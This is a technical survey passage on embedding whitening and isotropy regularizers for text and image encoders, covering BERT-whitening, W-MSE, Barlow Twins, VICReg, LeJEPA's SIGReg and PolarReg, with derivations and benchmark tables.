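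## Whitening, after training and during it

The uniformity loss depends on distances between embeddings, which hardly change when an encoder leaves most of its dimensions empty. Whitening acts directly on the covariance matrix and gives every direction the same variance. Researchers have used it to repair the embeddings of finished text encoders and to train image encoders. The image methods below don't use a contrastive loss, but they are meant to produce the same even spread. One group also tried whitening inside a contrastive loss.

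### The whitening matrix

Let $x$ be an embedding from a set with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Whitening replaces it with $z=W(x-\mu)$. The new covariance is $W\Sigma W^\top$, so $W$ has to make this product the identity. Because $\Sigma$ is symmetric, it factors as $U\Lambda U^\top$, where the columns of $U$ are the principal axes of the cloud and $\Lambda$ holds the variances along them. Choosing $W=\Lambda^{-1/2}U^\top$ gives

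$$W\Sigma W^\top=\Lambda^{-1/2}\,U^\top U\,\Lambda\,U^\top U\,\Lambda^{-1/2}=I$$

This $W$ rotates the cloud onto its principal axes and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Any further rotation keeps the covariance at $I$, so there are many whitening matrices, but they all produce the same cosines. One of them, $U\Lambda^{-1/2}U^\top$, rotates the cloud back to the original axes. If the variance along any principal axis is zero, the division fails and no whitening matrix exists.

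A two-dimensional example:

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}2/3&-1/3\\-1/3&2/3\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose a set of two-dimensional embeddings has variance 9 along the direction $(1,1)$ and variance 1 along $(1,-1)$. Whitening divides each embedding's component along the first direction by 3 and leaves the component along the second unchanged. Two embeddings at $(4,2)$ and $(2,4)$, measured from the mean, have the same component along the first direction and opposite components along the second. Their cosine is 0.8. Whitening moves them to $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, where their cosine is 0.

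Whether that is an improvement depends on what the two directions represent. If the strong direction mostly reflects sentence length, the original 0.8 was misleading. If it reflects the topic and the weak direction is noise, whitening has erased a real resemblance and raised the noise from 10% of the total variance to 50%. The covariance matrix is the same in both cases, so whitening makes the same change in both.

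### BERT-flow and BERT-whitening

The first target was BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words, without a contrastive loss. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) introduced BERT-flow, which leaves BERT unchanged and trains a second, invertible network $g$ to turn its sentence embeddings $u$ into standard Gaussian vectors. Training maximises

$$\mathbb E_u\Big[\log p\big(g(u)\big)+\log\Big|\det\frac{\partial g}{\partial u}\Big|\Big]$$

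where $p$ is the standard Gaussian density. The second term stops $g$ from shrinking every embedding to the origin, where $p$ is highest. *TSDAE* (2021) reimplemented the method and reproduced its published results. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024), a review, also collects criticisms of it, including slow training and one benchmark on which a version of it did worse than plain averaged BERT vectors.

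If $g$ may only shift the embeddings and multiply them by a matrix, the best solution to this objective is whitening. Su, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval*, showed that this much simpler map does about as well. Their procedure, now usually called BERT-whitening, has four steps:

1. Average BERT's first-layer and last-layer vectors to get one embedding per sentence.
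2. Compute $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from a collection of sentences, without labels.
3. Compute $W$, keeping only the $k$ directions of greatest variance if shorter vectors are wanted.
4. Apply $W$ to every embedding and compare the results by cosine.

Su and colleagues justify whitening by noting that the usual cosine formula assumes an orthonormal basis. They take uneven embeddings as a sign that the coordinates come from some other basis, which whitening corrects. They acknowledge that this is a heuristic. Embeddings could just as well be uneven because the sentences vary more in some respects than in others.

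They tested it on seven datasets in which people had rated how similar two sentences are. The score is the rank correlation between cosines and human ratings, times 100. In this table, BERT-flow and whitening were both fitted to the sentences of the dataset being tested, including its test sentences, but without the ratings.

| Dataset | Averaged BERT | BERT-flow | Whitening | Whitening, 256 of 768 dimensions |
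|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | 59.04 | 70.72 | 71.34 | 71.43 |
| STS-12 | 57.86 | 63.48 | 63.62 | 63.89 |
| STS-13 | 61.97 | 72.14 | 73.02 | 73.76 |
| STS-14 | 62.49 | 68.42 | 69.23 | 69.08 |
| STS-15 | 70.96 | 73.77 | 74.52 | 74.59 |
| STS-16 | 69.76 | 75.37 | 72.15 | 74.40 |
| SICK-R | 63.75 | 63.11 | 60.60 | 62.20 |

On the first six datasets, whitening raises the average from 63.7 to 70.7. BERT-flow also averages 70.7, so its neural network did no better than a matrix that takes a few lines of code. In *WhiteningBERT*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2021) found similar benefits from whitening with four pretrained models.

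The gain depends on which sentences are used to compute $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. When Su and colleagues computed them from a general collection of sentence pairs, the average over the same six datasets was 68.3. About two-thirds of the gain remained, and the rest had come from fitting the map to the test sentences.

### Where the gains shrink or vanish

The first exception is SICK-R, in the last row of the table, where whitening fitted to the dataset lowers the score by about 3 points. Keeping only 256 dimensions recovers half of the loss. Whitening with the map from the general collection and keeping 109 dimensions scores 66.52, which is better than BERT without whitening. Cutting dimensions removes the weakest directions, which whitening amplifies most, so these results fit the worry about noise. But Su and colleagues chose 109 by comparing test scores at every length, so 66.52 is an optimistic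 score.

The gains are also smaller for an encoder that has already learned to compare sentences, apparently because supervised training has already done much of what whitening does for BERT. Su and colleagues whitened Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT trained on labelled sentence pairs. Its average on the six datasets rose by 2.2 points, from 75.0 to 77.2, compared with 7 points for plain BERT, and its SICK-R score fell from 74.8 to 72.5.

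Clustering is a more basic problem. *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?* (Ait-Saada and Nadif, 2023) used text clustering as its test case, and Tsukagoshi and Sasano cite it for the finding that more isotropy does not necessarily improve clustering. A simple calculation shows how whitening can hurt. Suppose 100-dimensional embeddings form two equal clusters, centred at plus and minus 10 on one axis, with variance 1 in every direction within each cluster.

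| Average squared distance | Before whitening | After whitening |
|---|---|---|
| Two points in the same cluster | 200 | 198 |
| Two points in different clusters | 600 | 202 |

The gap between the clusters gave the first axis its high variance, so whitening shrinks that axis about tenfold. Afterwards, the squared distance between points in different clusters is only 2% larger than between points in the same cluster. A clustering program that relies on distances therefore loses nearly all of its signal, while a linear probe would lose none because it can undo the rescaling.

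All of this work concerns BERT and related models, which are now old. Whitening is still in use, however. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) applies it to embeddings when choosing training examples for language models. Nobody seems to have directly rerun the 2021 similarity tests on current text encoders, but two recent studies give some idea of what a rerun would find.

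Parupudi deleted the ten strongest directions from the embeddings, a blunter version of whitening, and this helped only the encoders with a few dominant coordinates. Parupudi presents the result as a simple check for whether cosine similarity is reliable on a given encoder, and it would be sensible to run that check before whitening.

The other is Tsukagoshi and Sasano's study of encoders that take instructions. Embeddings made with classification instructions were as uneven as those made for clustering. They were also so redundant that gte-Qwen2 scored higher with only 2 of its 3,584 dimensions (76.3) than E5-large did with all 1,024 (75.7). When an encoder puts the useful information in a few strong directions, whitening would give every other direction the same weight as those few. This would probably hurt clustering in particular, but nobody seems to have tested it.

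### Whitening every batch

Whitening can also be part of training. Ermolov, Siarohin and colleagues (2020), in *Whitening for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, built an image method, W-MSE, that has positive pairs but no negatives. For each batch $V$ of network outputs $v$, it computes the whitening matrix, applies it, scales the results to length 1 and pulls positive pairs together:

$$L_{\text{W-MSE}}=\frac1{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}\Big\|\frac{z_i}{\|z_i\|}-\frac{z_j}{\|z_j\|}\Big\|^2,\qquad z=W_V(v-\mu_V)$$

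Here $P$ is the set of positive pairs. Without whitening, this would be Wang and Isola's alignment loss, which an encoder can reduce to zero by giving every input the same output. Whitening returns each batch to unit variance before the loss is computed, so the encoder can't lower the loss by crowding its outputs together.

Giving every dimension equal variance is not enough, because a network can do that by repeating one feature in every dimension. Ermolov and colleagues tested this weaker condition by replacing whitening with a step that standardises each dimension separately and leaves correlations in place. On CIFAR-10 the loss fell to zero within 50 epochs (passes through the data), but linear-probe accuracy was only 68.15%, against about 92% with whitening.

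The method needs larger batches as the number of dimensions grows, because a covariance matrix estimated from too few samples is unstable. Ermolov and colleagues split each batch into parts with twice as many samples as dimensions and whiten each part separately. Each part needs 128 samples for 64 dimensions and 256 for 128, and would need 16,384 for 8,192.

On ImageNet, W-MSE reached 69.4% after 100 epochs and 72.6% after 400, compared with 66.5% and 69.8% for SimCLR. But W-MSE used four distorted versions of each image, while SimCLR uses two. Ermolov and colleagues also ran W-MSE with two versions on four smaller datasets, and it scored 0.2 to 0.7 points below their own SimCLR runs on all of them. So at least part of the ImageNet advantage probably comes from the extra versions, which a method without negatives can fit into a batch more easily.

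They also whitened the embeddings inside a contrastive loss, which is the closest any of this work comes to the question of whether contrastive encoders benefit. On CIFAR-10, after 200 epochs:

| Contrastive loss on | Linear-probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Embeddings of length 1 | 89.66% |
| Whitened embeddings of length 1 | training diverged |
| Embeddings of any length | 79.48% |
| Whitened embeddings of any length | 77.39% |

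Whitening made results worse in both comparisons. These results come from one small dataset, but they suggest that whitening is useful as a substitute for negatives and helps little when combined with them.

### Barlow Twins and VICReg

Two later methods, also without a contrastive loss, replace the exact whitening step with a penalty. Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, feed two distorted versions of each image through the same network and compute the correlation $C_{ij}$, over the batch, between output $i$ for the first version and output $j$ for the second. The loss pushes this matrix towards the identity:

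$$L_{\text{BT}}=\sum_i(1-C_{ii})^2+\lambda\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}C_{ij}^2,\qquad \lambda=0.005$$

The first sum asks each output to agree across the two versions of an image. The second asks different outputs to carry different information.

Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, split the job into three terms. For batches $Z$ and $Z'$ of $n$ embeddings with $d$ dimensions, the loss is

$$L_{\text{VICReg}}=\frac{25}{n}\sum_i\|z_i-z_i'\|^2+25\,[v(Z)+v(Z')]+c(Z)+c(Z')$$

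$$v(Z)=\frac1d\sum_j\max\big(0,\,1-\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(z^j)+\epsilon}\big),\qquad c(Z)=\frac1d\sum_{i\ne j}\operatorname{Cov}(Z)_{ij}^2$$

The term $v$ penalizes any dimension $z^j$ whose standard deviation falls below 1, and $c$ penalizes covariance between dimensions. The square root in the standard deviation matters because the gradient of the variance itself approaches zero near collapse, so a penalty on the variance would do little to prevent it.

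Both methods reached 73.2% on the ImageNet linear probe after 1,000 epochs. SimCLR reached 69.3% with the same network, ResNet-50 (its 76.5% came from a much larger one), and a newer version of MoCo reached 71.1%. The 3.9-point gap over SimCLR doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the methods also differ in their image distortions and projection heads. BYOL, which trains a network to predict the output of a slowly updated copy of itself, reached 74.3% without negatives or a decorrelation penalty.

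Barlow Twins is much less sensitive to batch size than SimCLR. With 256 images per batch, its accuracy hardly changed, while SimCLR lost about 4 points. Barlow Twins also kept improving as Zbontar and colleagues widened the projection head's output, whereas SimCLR and BYOL leveled off early. Bardes and colleagues report that VICReg also needs no large batches and benefits from a wide head, though their main runs used batches of 2,048.

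These settings show how far the penalty is from actual whitening. A correlation matrix computed from 2,048 images has rank at most 2,047, so it can't equal the identity in 8,192 dimensions. Even with a perfect diagonal, the typical off-diagonal correlation in a batch is at least 0.019, and with 256 images at least 0.06. W-MSE could not run at all in this regime, since the covariance matrix would have no inverse. A penalty only needs to push in the right direction on average. (A soft penalty also beat a hard constraint when Chakraborty, Dolz and Ben Ayed (2026), in *ORION*, spread out the text embeddings of class names.)

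As in SimCLR, all three methods apply their loss to the output of the projection head, so the embeddings they spread evenly are discarded with the head after training. Bardes and colleagues say that decorrelating the head's output also decorrelates the layer before the head, but the loss doesn't force that layer to be white.

Decorrelation adds 11 to 14 points of accuracy when nothing else prevents redundancy. In Barlow Twins, dropping the second sum, which decorrelates the embedding dimensions, lowered accuracy from 71.4% to 57.3% in 300-epoch runs. Dropping the first sum instead lowered it to 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. In VICReg, dropping the covariance term lowered accuracy from 68.6% to 57.5% in 100-epoch runs, and dropping the variance term as well made training collapse. But when Bardes and colleagues added these penalties to BYOL, which already avoids collapse,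 the variance term raised accuracy from 69.3% to 70.2%, and adding the covariance term lowered it to 69.5%. Most of the benefit seems to come from preventing collapse, and spreading embeddings more evenly beyond that seems to add little.

VICReg has one further advantage for systems like CLIP. It regularizes each encoder separately, which is the remedy that Wang and Isola's sentence experiment could not test cleanly. Bardes and colleagues trained an image encoder and a text encoder on MS-COCO and counted how often the correct match came first:

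| Loss | Caption for an image | Image for a caption |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive (VSE++, 2018) | 30.3% | 41.3% |
| Barlow Twins | 31.4% | 42.9% |
| VICReg | 33.6% | 45.2% |

Here separate regularization beat a contrastive loss, but the contrastive loss was an early one and the dataset was small. None of the three image papers tests adversarial perturbations, so they don't show whether decorrelated encoders are more robust to them.

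### What an identity covariance leaves open

Whitening fixes the mean and covariance of the set it was computed from. If the embeddings are jointly Gaussian, these determine the whole distribution. Otherwise, the embeddings can still be very uneven. For example, let $a$ and $b$ be independent coin flips with values plus and minus 1, and let the embedding be $(a,\,b,\,ab)$. Each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, and no two are correlated, so the covariance is $I$ and the IsoScore is 1. Yet the first two coordinates determine the third. *Beyond Pairwise Correlations* (2024) starts from this limitation of Barlow Twins, whose loss removes correlations between pairs of dimensions but not higher-order redundancy.

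Whitening doesn't guarantee a low average cosine, because cosine ignores length. In one dimension, suppose a fifth of the embeddings equal 2 and the rest equal −0.5. Their mean is 0 and their variance is 1, so the set is white. Scaling them to length 1 turns each 2 into 1 and each −0.5 into −1. The mean is then −0.6, so the average cosine is 0.36.

Recent work on image encoders tries to control more than the variance and covariance of the embeddings. *Radial-VCReg* (2026) keeps the penalties on both and also pushes the lengths of the embeddings towards those of Gaussian vectors. SIGReg, the regularizer in LeJEPA, tests the shape of the embedding distribution along random directions.

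## LeJEPA: training image encoders towards an isotropic Gaussian

Whitening and its softer variants control only the mean and covariance of the embeddings. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, targeted the whole distribution. Their method trains image encoders without a contrastive loss or negative pairs, and pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian with zero mean and covariance $I$. They also offer a proof that this is the best distribution when the later task is unknown. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, showed that the method does not reach this target, and argued that the target is too strict.

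### The objective

JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, LeCun's name for an encoder trained so that the embedding of one view of an input predicts the embedding of another. For images, the views are usually distorted crops. Like the alignment loss, the prediction loss alone allows complete collapse. Earlier methods prevent this with techniques such as a teacher network, which in BYOL is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. LeJEPA replaces these techniques with a single penalty, SIGReg.

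For each of $B$ images, training makes $V$ crops, by default two large ones and six small ones. Let $z_{n,v}$ be the embedding of crop $v$ of image $n$, and let $\mu_n$ be the mean embedding of that image's large crops. The loss is

$$L=\frac{1-\lambda}{BV}\sum_{n,v}\|z_{n,v}-\mu_n\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{V}\sum_v\text{SIGReg}\big(z_{1,v},\dots,z_{B,v}\big)$$

LeJEPA's loss has two terms. The alignment term pulls the embeddings of crops from the same image together, and the second term penalizes the difference between the distribution of embeddings in a batch and an isotropic Gaussian. Balestriero and LeCun recommend $\lambda=0.05$ for the weight that balances the two terms. As in SimCLR, the loss acts on the output of a projection head, but LeJEPA does not rescale the embeddings to unit length.

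### Why a Gaussian

The argument begins with a linear probe trained with a ridge penalty, which shrinks the probe's weights to prevent overfitting. Let $v_k$ be the variance of the embeddings along principal axis $k$, and let $c$ be the penalty divided by the number of labelled examples. If the labels depend only on axis $k$, the penalty shrinks the fitted weight by a fraction $c/(v_k+c)$. With $c=0.1$, that is 9% on an axis with variance 1 and 50% on an axis with variance 0.1. Any uneven encoder therefore has more bias than an even one with the same total variance when the labels depend only on the uneven encoder's lowest-variance axis.

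A second lemma removes the penalty and considers noise in the labels. With $n$ examples and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the fitted weights have total variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_k\frac1{v_k}$$

For a fixed total $\sum_k v_k$, this is smallest when all the $v_k$ are equal. But the lemma is about errors in the weights, not in the predictions. If two axes have variances 1.9 and 0.1, $\sum_k 1/v_k$ is 10.5, compared with 2 if both variances are 1. Nearly all of the excess is error in the weight on the weaker axis, along which the embeddings hardly vary. Axis $k$ adds $v_k\cdot\sigma^2/(nv_k)=\sigma^2/n$ to the variance of a prediction, whatever $v_k$ is, so without a penalty the uneven encoder predicts just as well.

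Both lemmas concern only the covariance. The Gaussian shape comes from a third result, about predicting a label by averaging the labels of all training points within a radius $r$. If the embeddings are denser on one side of the query, more neighbours come from that side and the average leans towards their labels. For a label function $\eta$ and an embedding density $p$ in $d$ dimensions, the bias is approximately

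$$\frac{r^2}{d+2}\Big(\nabla\eta\cdot\nabla\log p+\tfrac12\Delta\eta\Big)$$

Balestriero and LeCun square this and average it over queries. They assume that the gradient of $\eta$ is equally likely to point in any direction and has the same average size everywhere. The part of the error that depends on $p$ is then proportional to the Fisher information,

$$J(p)=\int\|\nabla\log p(z)\|^2\,p(z)\,dz\;\ge\;\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^{-1}=\sum_k\frac1{v_k}$$

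The inequality becomes an equality only for a Gaussian, and for a given total variance, the sum on the right is smallest when the variances are equal. The isotropic Gaussian is therefore the unique minimiser for that total variance. LeJEPA reaches the same answer for kernel regression, a smoother way of averaging neighbours, but the proof there minimises an upper bound on the error.

### SIGReg step by step

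Testing directly whether a few hundred points in hundreds of dimensions are Gaussian is slow and unreliable. SIGReg relies on the Cramér–Wold theorem, by which two distributions are identical if all their one-dimensional projections are. An isotropic Gaussian with covariance $I$ looks like the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1, from every direction. The procedure is:

1. Draw random unit vectors $a$. The recommended number is 1,024, with a new set at every training step.
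2. Project the $N$ embeddings onto each $a$, which gives the numbers $x_n=a\cdot z_n$.
3. Compute their empirical characteristic function, $\hat\varphi_a(t)=\frac1N\sum_n e^{itx_n}$.
4. Compare it with $e^{-t^2/2}$, the characteristic function of the bell curve, using the Epps–Pulley statistic:

$$T(a)=N\int\big|\hat\varphi_a(t)-e^{-t^2/2}\big|^2\,w(t)\,dt$$

5. Average $T(a)$ over the directions.

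Here $w$ is a Gaussian weight that keeps the integral finite, and 17 values of $t$ between −5 and 5 are enough to approximate the integral. For each data point $x$, $e^{itx}$ is the point on the unit circle at angle $tx$, which moves around the circle at speed $t$ as $x$ increases. The characteristic function at $t$ is the average of these points over the data.

This can detect patterns that whitening does not remove. In the coin-flip example $(a,b,ab)$, the covariance was already $I$. The projection onto the first axis takes only the values 1 and −1, so its characteristic function is $\cos t$. At $t=3$ this is −0.99, whereas a standard Gaussian would give 0.01.

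Balestriero and LeCun considered other one-dimensional tests. Comparing only the mean and standard deviation would turn SIGReg into VICReg as the number of directions grows. Adding higher moments leads to unstable gradients, which grow without limit for distant points. Tests based on sorted values are hard to run across many processors. The Epps–Pulley statistic needs only averages, and its gradient stays bounded even for distant points.

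LeJEPA tests SIGReg without an encoder on 100 points drawn from a 1,024-dimensional Gaussian, with two of the coordinates rearranged into an X shape. Gradient descent on SIGReg, with ten new directions at each step, removed the X. Redrawing the directions seems to be essential. With $M$ fixed directions, the paper's bound on the remaining error shrinks like $M^{-2\alpha/(d-1)}$, where $\alpha$ measures the smoothness of the distribution. For $d=64$ and $\alpha=2$, going from one direction to 1,024 lowers the bound by only about a third. In the paper's experiments, 16 directions redrawn at every step could beat thousands of fixed ones.

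### Results on images

LeJEPA trains reliably with a simple setup. Balestriero and LeCun tried about 50 network designs on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and all of them reached between 91.5% and 95% accuracy on the linear probe. On full ImageNet, the best result was 79%, with a large vision transformer (ViT), a network that processes an image as a grid of patches. The training loss can also help one choose settings without labels, because it tracks later accuracy. The rank correlation between the two was about 0.85, and almost 0.99 after dividing the loss by $\lambda^{0.4}$.

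On a dataset of 11,000 galaxy pictures, small encoders trained from scratch with LeJEPA did better than DINOv2 and DINOv3, which were trained on very large collections of ordinary photographs. This is good evidence that LeJEPA suits specialised data.

Balestriero and LeCun also say that LeJEPA consistently outperforms I-JEPA, an earlier method that predicts the embeddings of hidden parts of an image. The averages over eight datasets are closer than that:

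| Encoder, trained on ImageNet | 1 label per class | 10 labels per class | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA, ViT, 304M parameters, 100 epochs | 29.6% | 61.0% | 79.5% |
| LeJEPA, ConvNeXt, 660M parameters, 100 epochs | 31.6% | 60.7% | 77.6% |
| I-JEPA, ViT, 632M parameters, 300 epochs | 30.2% | 60.5% | 78.5% |
| I-JEPA with a later improvement (STOP) | 32.1% | 62.9% | 80.7% |

Each LeJEPA encoder beats plain I-JEPA in two of the three columns, and the improved I-JEPA beats the LeJEPA encoders in all three. But LeJEPA needed a third as many epochs as I-JEPA and, in the first row, half as many parameters. Balestriero and LeCun did not test adversarial perturbations.

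In one of LeJEPA's smaller experiments, widening the projection head's output from 64 to 1,024 dimensions lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.8 to 1.6 points. This is odd given the theory, and Barlow Twins, by contrast, kept improving with width. Das and Chaudhari's analysis suggests that accuracy fell because SIGReg becomes a weaker test as the dimension grows.

### Collapsed batches that pass the test

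Das and Chaudhari tested how unevenly a batch of embeddings can be spread and still pass SIGReg as an isotropic Gaussian. They confined 256 embeddings to a random $r$-dimensional subspace of a 64-dimensional space and moved them within it by gradient descent to minimize SIGReg. They then drew 1,000 batches from an isotropic Gaussian, and rejected a confined batch if its SIGReg value was higher than those of 95% of the Gaussian batches.

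With $r=48$, a quarter of the dimensions were empty, yet every batch passed, with lower SIGReg values than any true Gaussian batch. With $r=32$, 90% still passed. In 256 dimensions, a batch with three-quarters of the dimensions empty also passed. Using more random directions made no difference, but a batch of 1,024 was large enough to detect the collapse at $r=48$.

A short calculation explains most of this. Suppose the embeddings are Gaussian with variance $d/r$ along $r$ axes and zero along the others, so that the total variance is still $d$. Along a random direction $a$, the variance of the projections is $a^\top\Sigma a$. Its average over directions is 1, exactly as for the target, so a collapse shows up only in how much the variance differs from one direction to another. For a symmetric matrix $A$ with trace zero, the average of $(a^\top Aa)^2$ is $2\operatorname{tr}(A^2)/(d(d+2))$.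 Here $A=\Sigma-I$ and $\operatorname{tr}(A^2)=d^2/r-d$, which gives

$$\operatorname{Var}_a\big(a^\top\Sigma a\big)=\frac{2(d-r)}{r(d+2)}$$

Sampling also produces differences. Even for a perfect Gaussian, the variance measured from $N$ projected points fluctuates, with a variance of about $2/N$. SIGReg can detect a collapse only when the differences caused by the collapse are clearly larger than those caused by sampling.

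| Dimensions in use | $2(d-r)/(r(d+2))$ | $2/N$ for 256 images | $2/N$ for 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 of 64 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| 32 of 64 | 0.030 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| 192 of 256 | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.002 |

In the first row, the signal barely exceeds the noise with 256 images and is five times the noise with 1,024. More directions don't help because every direction has the same expected signal. The third row has the same share of empty dimensions as the first but four times as many dimensions, and the signal falls to about a third of the noise. Most batches in the second row passed despite a signal four times the noise, probably because the formula describes random samples, while Das and Chaudhari optimised their batches to pass.

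SIGReg can push an encoder towards an isotropic Gaussian even when its test accepts a collapsed batch, because its value is higher on average for random collapsed batches than for Gaussian ones. This push accumulates over thousands of training steps, but it is weak and the alignment term works against it. Das and Chaudhari followed a 64-dimensional encoder on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The participation ratio of its embeddings was 22.6 after 40 epochs and about 40 after 200, which corresponds to a rise in IsoScore from 0.34 to 0.62.

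So LeJEPA does not reach an isotropic Gaussian, but its embeddings aren't badly crowded either. GPT-2 scored 0.002 on IsoScore, and the best text encoder in the first section's table scored 0.39. In *UR-JEPA* (Le, 2026), LeJEPA comes closer to its target with a 32-dimensional output. The strongest principal axis there has at most 3.6 times the variance of the weakest, which implies an IsoScore of at least 0.67. This fits Das and Chaudhari's finding that the test works better in fewer dimensions.

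### Why alignment ties length to direction

Das and Chaudhari's second objection would hold even if SIGReg were a perfect test. If embeddings followed an isotropic Gaussian, their length would be independent of their direction, but the alignment term makes the two dependent.

The alignment term favours short embeddings for images whose crops disagree in direction. Suppose all crops of image $i$ have embeddings of the same length $\rho_i$, which Das and Chaudhari found to be nearly true in trained encoders. The alignment term is then proportional to $\sum_i\rho_i^2D_i$, where the disagreement $D_i$ is the sum of squared distances of the crops' directions from their mean. If two images have disagreements of 0.1 and 0.4 and embeddings of length 15 and 17 respectively, the sum is $225\times0.1+289\times0.4=138.1$. Exchanging the lengths lowers the sum to 118.9 and leaves the overall distribution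 of lengths unchanged.

Those images tend to be ambiguous, for example because the animal is small or partly hidden, and their embeddings tend to lie between classes. An embedding's length then depends on its direction. Das and Chaudhari saw this in an encoder trained with SIGReg, where pictures of black-footed ferrets that were far from the centre of their class had shorter embeddings than typical ones.

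### PolarReg

To separate the two objections, Das and Chaudhari split the Gaussian target into three conditions. A random vector in $d$ dimensions follows the isotropic Gaussian exactly when:

- its length follows the chi distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, which is concentrated around $\sqrt d$;
- its direction is uniform on the sphere;
- its length and direction are independent.

They enforce the first condition by sorting the lengths in a batch and penalizing their squared distances from the sorted values expected under a chi distribution. For the second, they do the same with the cosines between all pairs of images, which have a known distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/d$ when the directions are uniform. A separate penalty on statistical dependence can enforce the third condition.

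The penalty on cosines detects collapse much better than SIGReg does. For 256 uniform directions in 64 dimensions, the average squared cosine is 0.0156, with a standard deviation of about 0.0001. If the embeddings occupy only 48 dimensions, the average is at least 0.0170 however they are arranged, which is 11 standard deviations above the average for uniform directions. In Das and Chaudhari's experiment, this penalty rejected every collapsed batch that SIGReg had accepted.

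They call the first two penalties together PolarReg-naive. The final version, PolarReg, has the same two goals but a different way of reaching them. At each step it calculates a slightly better length and direction for every embedding and pulls the embedding towards that point. This removes the need to retune the weights of the penalties for each dataset. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset, with a 256-dimensional output and 100 epochs of training:

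| Regularizer | Linear-probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| SIGReg | 78.92% |
| PolarReg-naive with the independence penalty | 79.98% |
| PolarReg-naive | 81.00% |
| PolarReg | 82.42% |

Each row changes one thing. Enforcing the Gaussian more strictly added 1.1 points, which supports isotropy as a target. Dropping the independence penalty added 1.0 point, and the better optimisation method added another 1.4. Only the gain from dropping the penalty is evidence against the Gaussian, and it has another possible explanation. In 256 dimensions, the chi distribution keeps most lengths within about 5% of the average, which limits how much the encoder can gain by varying them. The penalty may have lowered accuracy partly because it added another noisy term to optimise. Das and Chaudhari also report SIGReg at only one setting, $\lambda=0.05$, although they note that its accuracy on ImageNet-100 varies by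 up to 7.7 points with $\lambda$.

On full ImageNet they compared PolarReg with LeJEPA and with VISReg, a 2026 variant of LeJEPA that compares the same kind of random projections with a Gaussian by Wasserstein distance:

| Encoder and training | LeJEPA | VISReg | PolarReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, 100 epochs | 72.1% | – | 75.5% |
| ViT-Base, 400 epochs | – | 75.7% | 76.7% |
| ViT-Large, 100 epochs | 75.6% | 75.6% | 77.2% |
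| ViT-Large, 400 epochs | – | 77.0% | 78.8% |

PolarReg scores highest in every row. With ViT-Large, it matched VISReg's 400-epoch result after 86 epochs. Its margin over LeJEPA is less certain, since Balestriero and LeCun report 77.1% for their own ViT-Large, measured with a probe trained alongside the encoder. At the smaller size, older methods with teacher networks still score higher than PolarReg. One of them, iBOT, reached 79.8% with ViT-Base after 400 epochs.

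Das and Chaudhari disagree with LeJEPA less than their paper's title suggests. They reject only the independence of length and direction, and PolarReg still trains the directions to be uniform over the sphere. They prove that, under PolarReg's two conditions, the average of $(e\cdot u)^2$ for an embedding $u$ and any unit vector $e$ lies within $2/\sqrt d$ of 1. In 256 dimensions, this keeps the variance along every axis between about 0.88 and 1.12. An encoder that met PolarReg's target exactly would have an average cosine of zero and an IsoScore of about 0.98 or more. In the Tiny-ImageNet experiment, PolarReg-naive had a participation ratio of 49 to 53 out of 64 and was more isotropic than the LeJEPA encoder.

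Leaving the length free makes it useful for judging which predictions to trust. In a PolarReg encoder, the linear probe was right on 76.7% of ImageNet test images, but on 91.8% of the tenth with the longest embeddings. Short embeddings also helped to flag unfamiliar inputs. Das and Chaudhari measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image has a shorter embedding than a randomly chosen ordinary one. The AUROC was 0.95 for retina scans and 0.80 for galaxies, but 0.50, no better than guessing, for slightly blurred photographs. They did not test images altered to fool the encoder, and an attacker might well find a perturbation that leaves the length unchanged.

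### Tasks with structure, and other target shapes

Balestriero and LeCun's theorem protects against the worst possible task. Das and Chaudhari reply that natural tasks have structure and can benefit from uneven embeddings. The two-axis encoder from earlier makes it possible to compare these positions. Suppose the probe learns from 100 labels with noise of variance 1, and the quantity to be predicted has variance 1 and depends on only one axis, $k$. If the sample covariance matches the true one, the expected squared error is

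$$\Big(\frac{c}{v_k+c}\Big)^2+\frac1{100}\sum_j\Big(\frac{v_j}{v_j+c}\Big)^2$$

The first part is the bias from shrinking the weight, and the second is the effect of noisy labels.

| Variances on the two axes | Ridge penalty | Task on first axis | Task on second axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | $c=0.1$ | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 1.9 and 0.1 | $c=0.1$ | 0.014 | 0.262 |
| 1 and 1 | best for each task | 0.020 | 0.020 |
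| 1.9 and 0.1 | best for each task | 0.014 | 0.020 |

With a fixed penalty, uneven embeddings cause the harm described in the theorem. The uneven encoder does somewhat better on one task but ten times worse on the other. But when there are enough labels to tune the penalty, the tuned probe does better on the first task with the uneven encoder and almost as well on the second. The harm matters most when there are few labels relative to the number of dimensions, because lowering the penalty then lets the probe fit the noise.

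The argument for the Gaussian shape depends on a stronger assumption, that labels change at the same average rate everywhere in the embedding space, which isn't true of real classes. If cats and dogs form two clusters, the label stays constant inside each cluster and changes in the gap between them, where there are few embeddings. Averaging the labels of neighbouring embeddings then works very well, even though the steep edges of the clusters give the distribution a high Fisher information.

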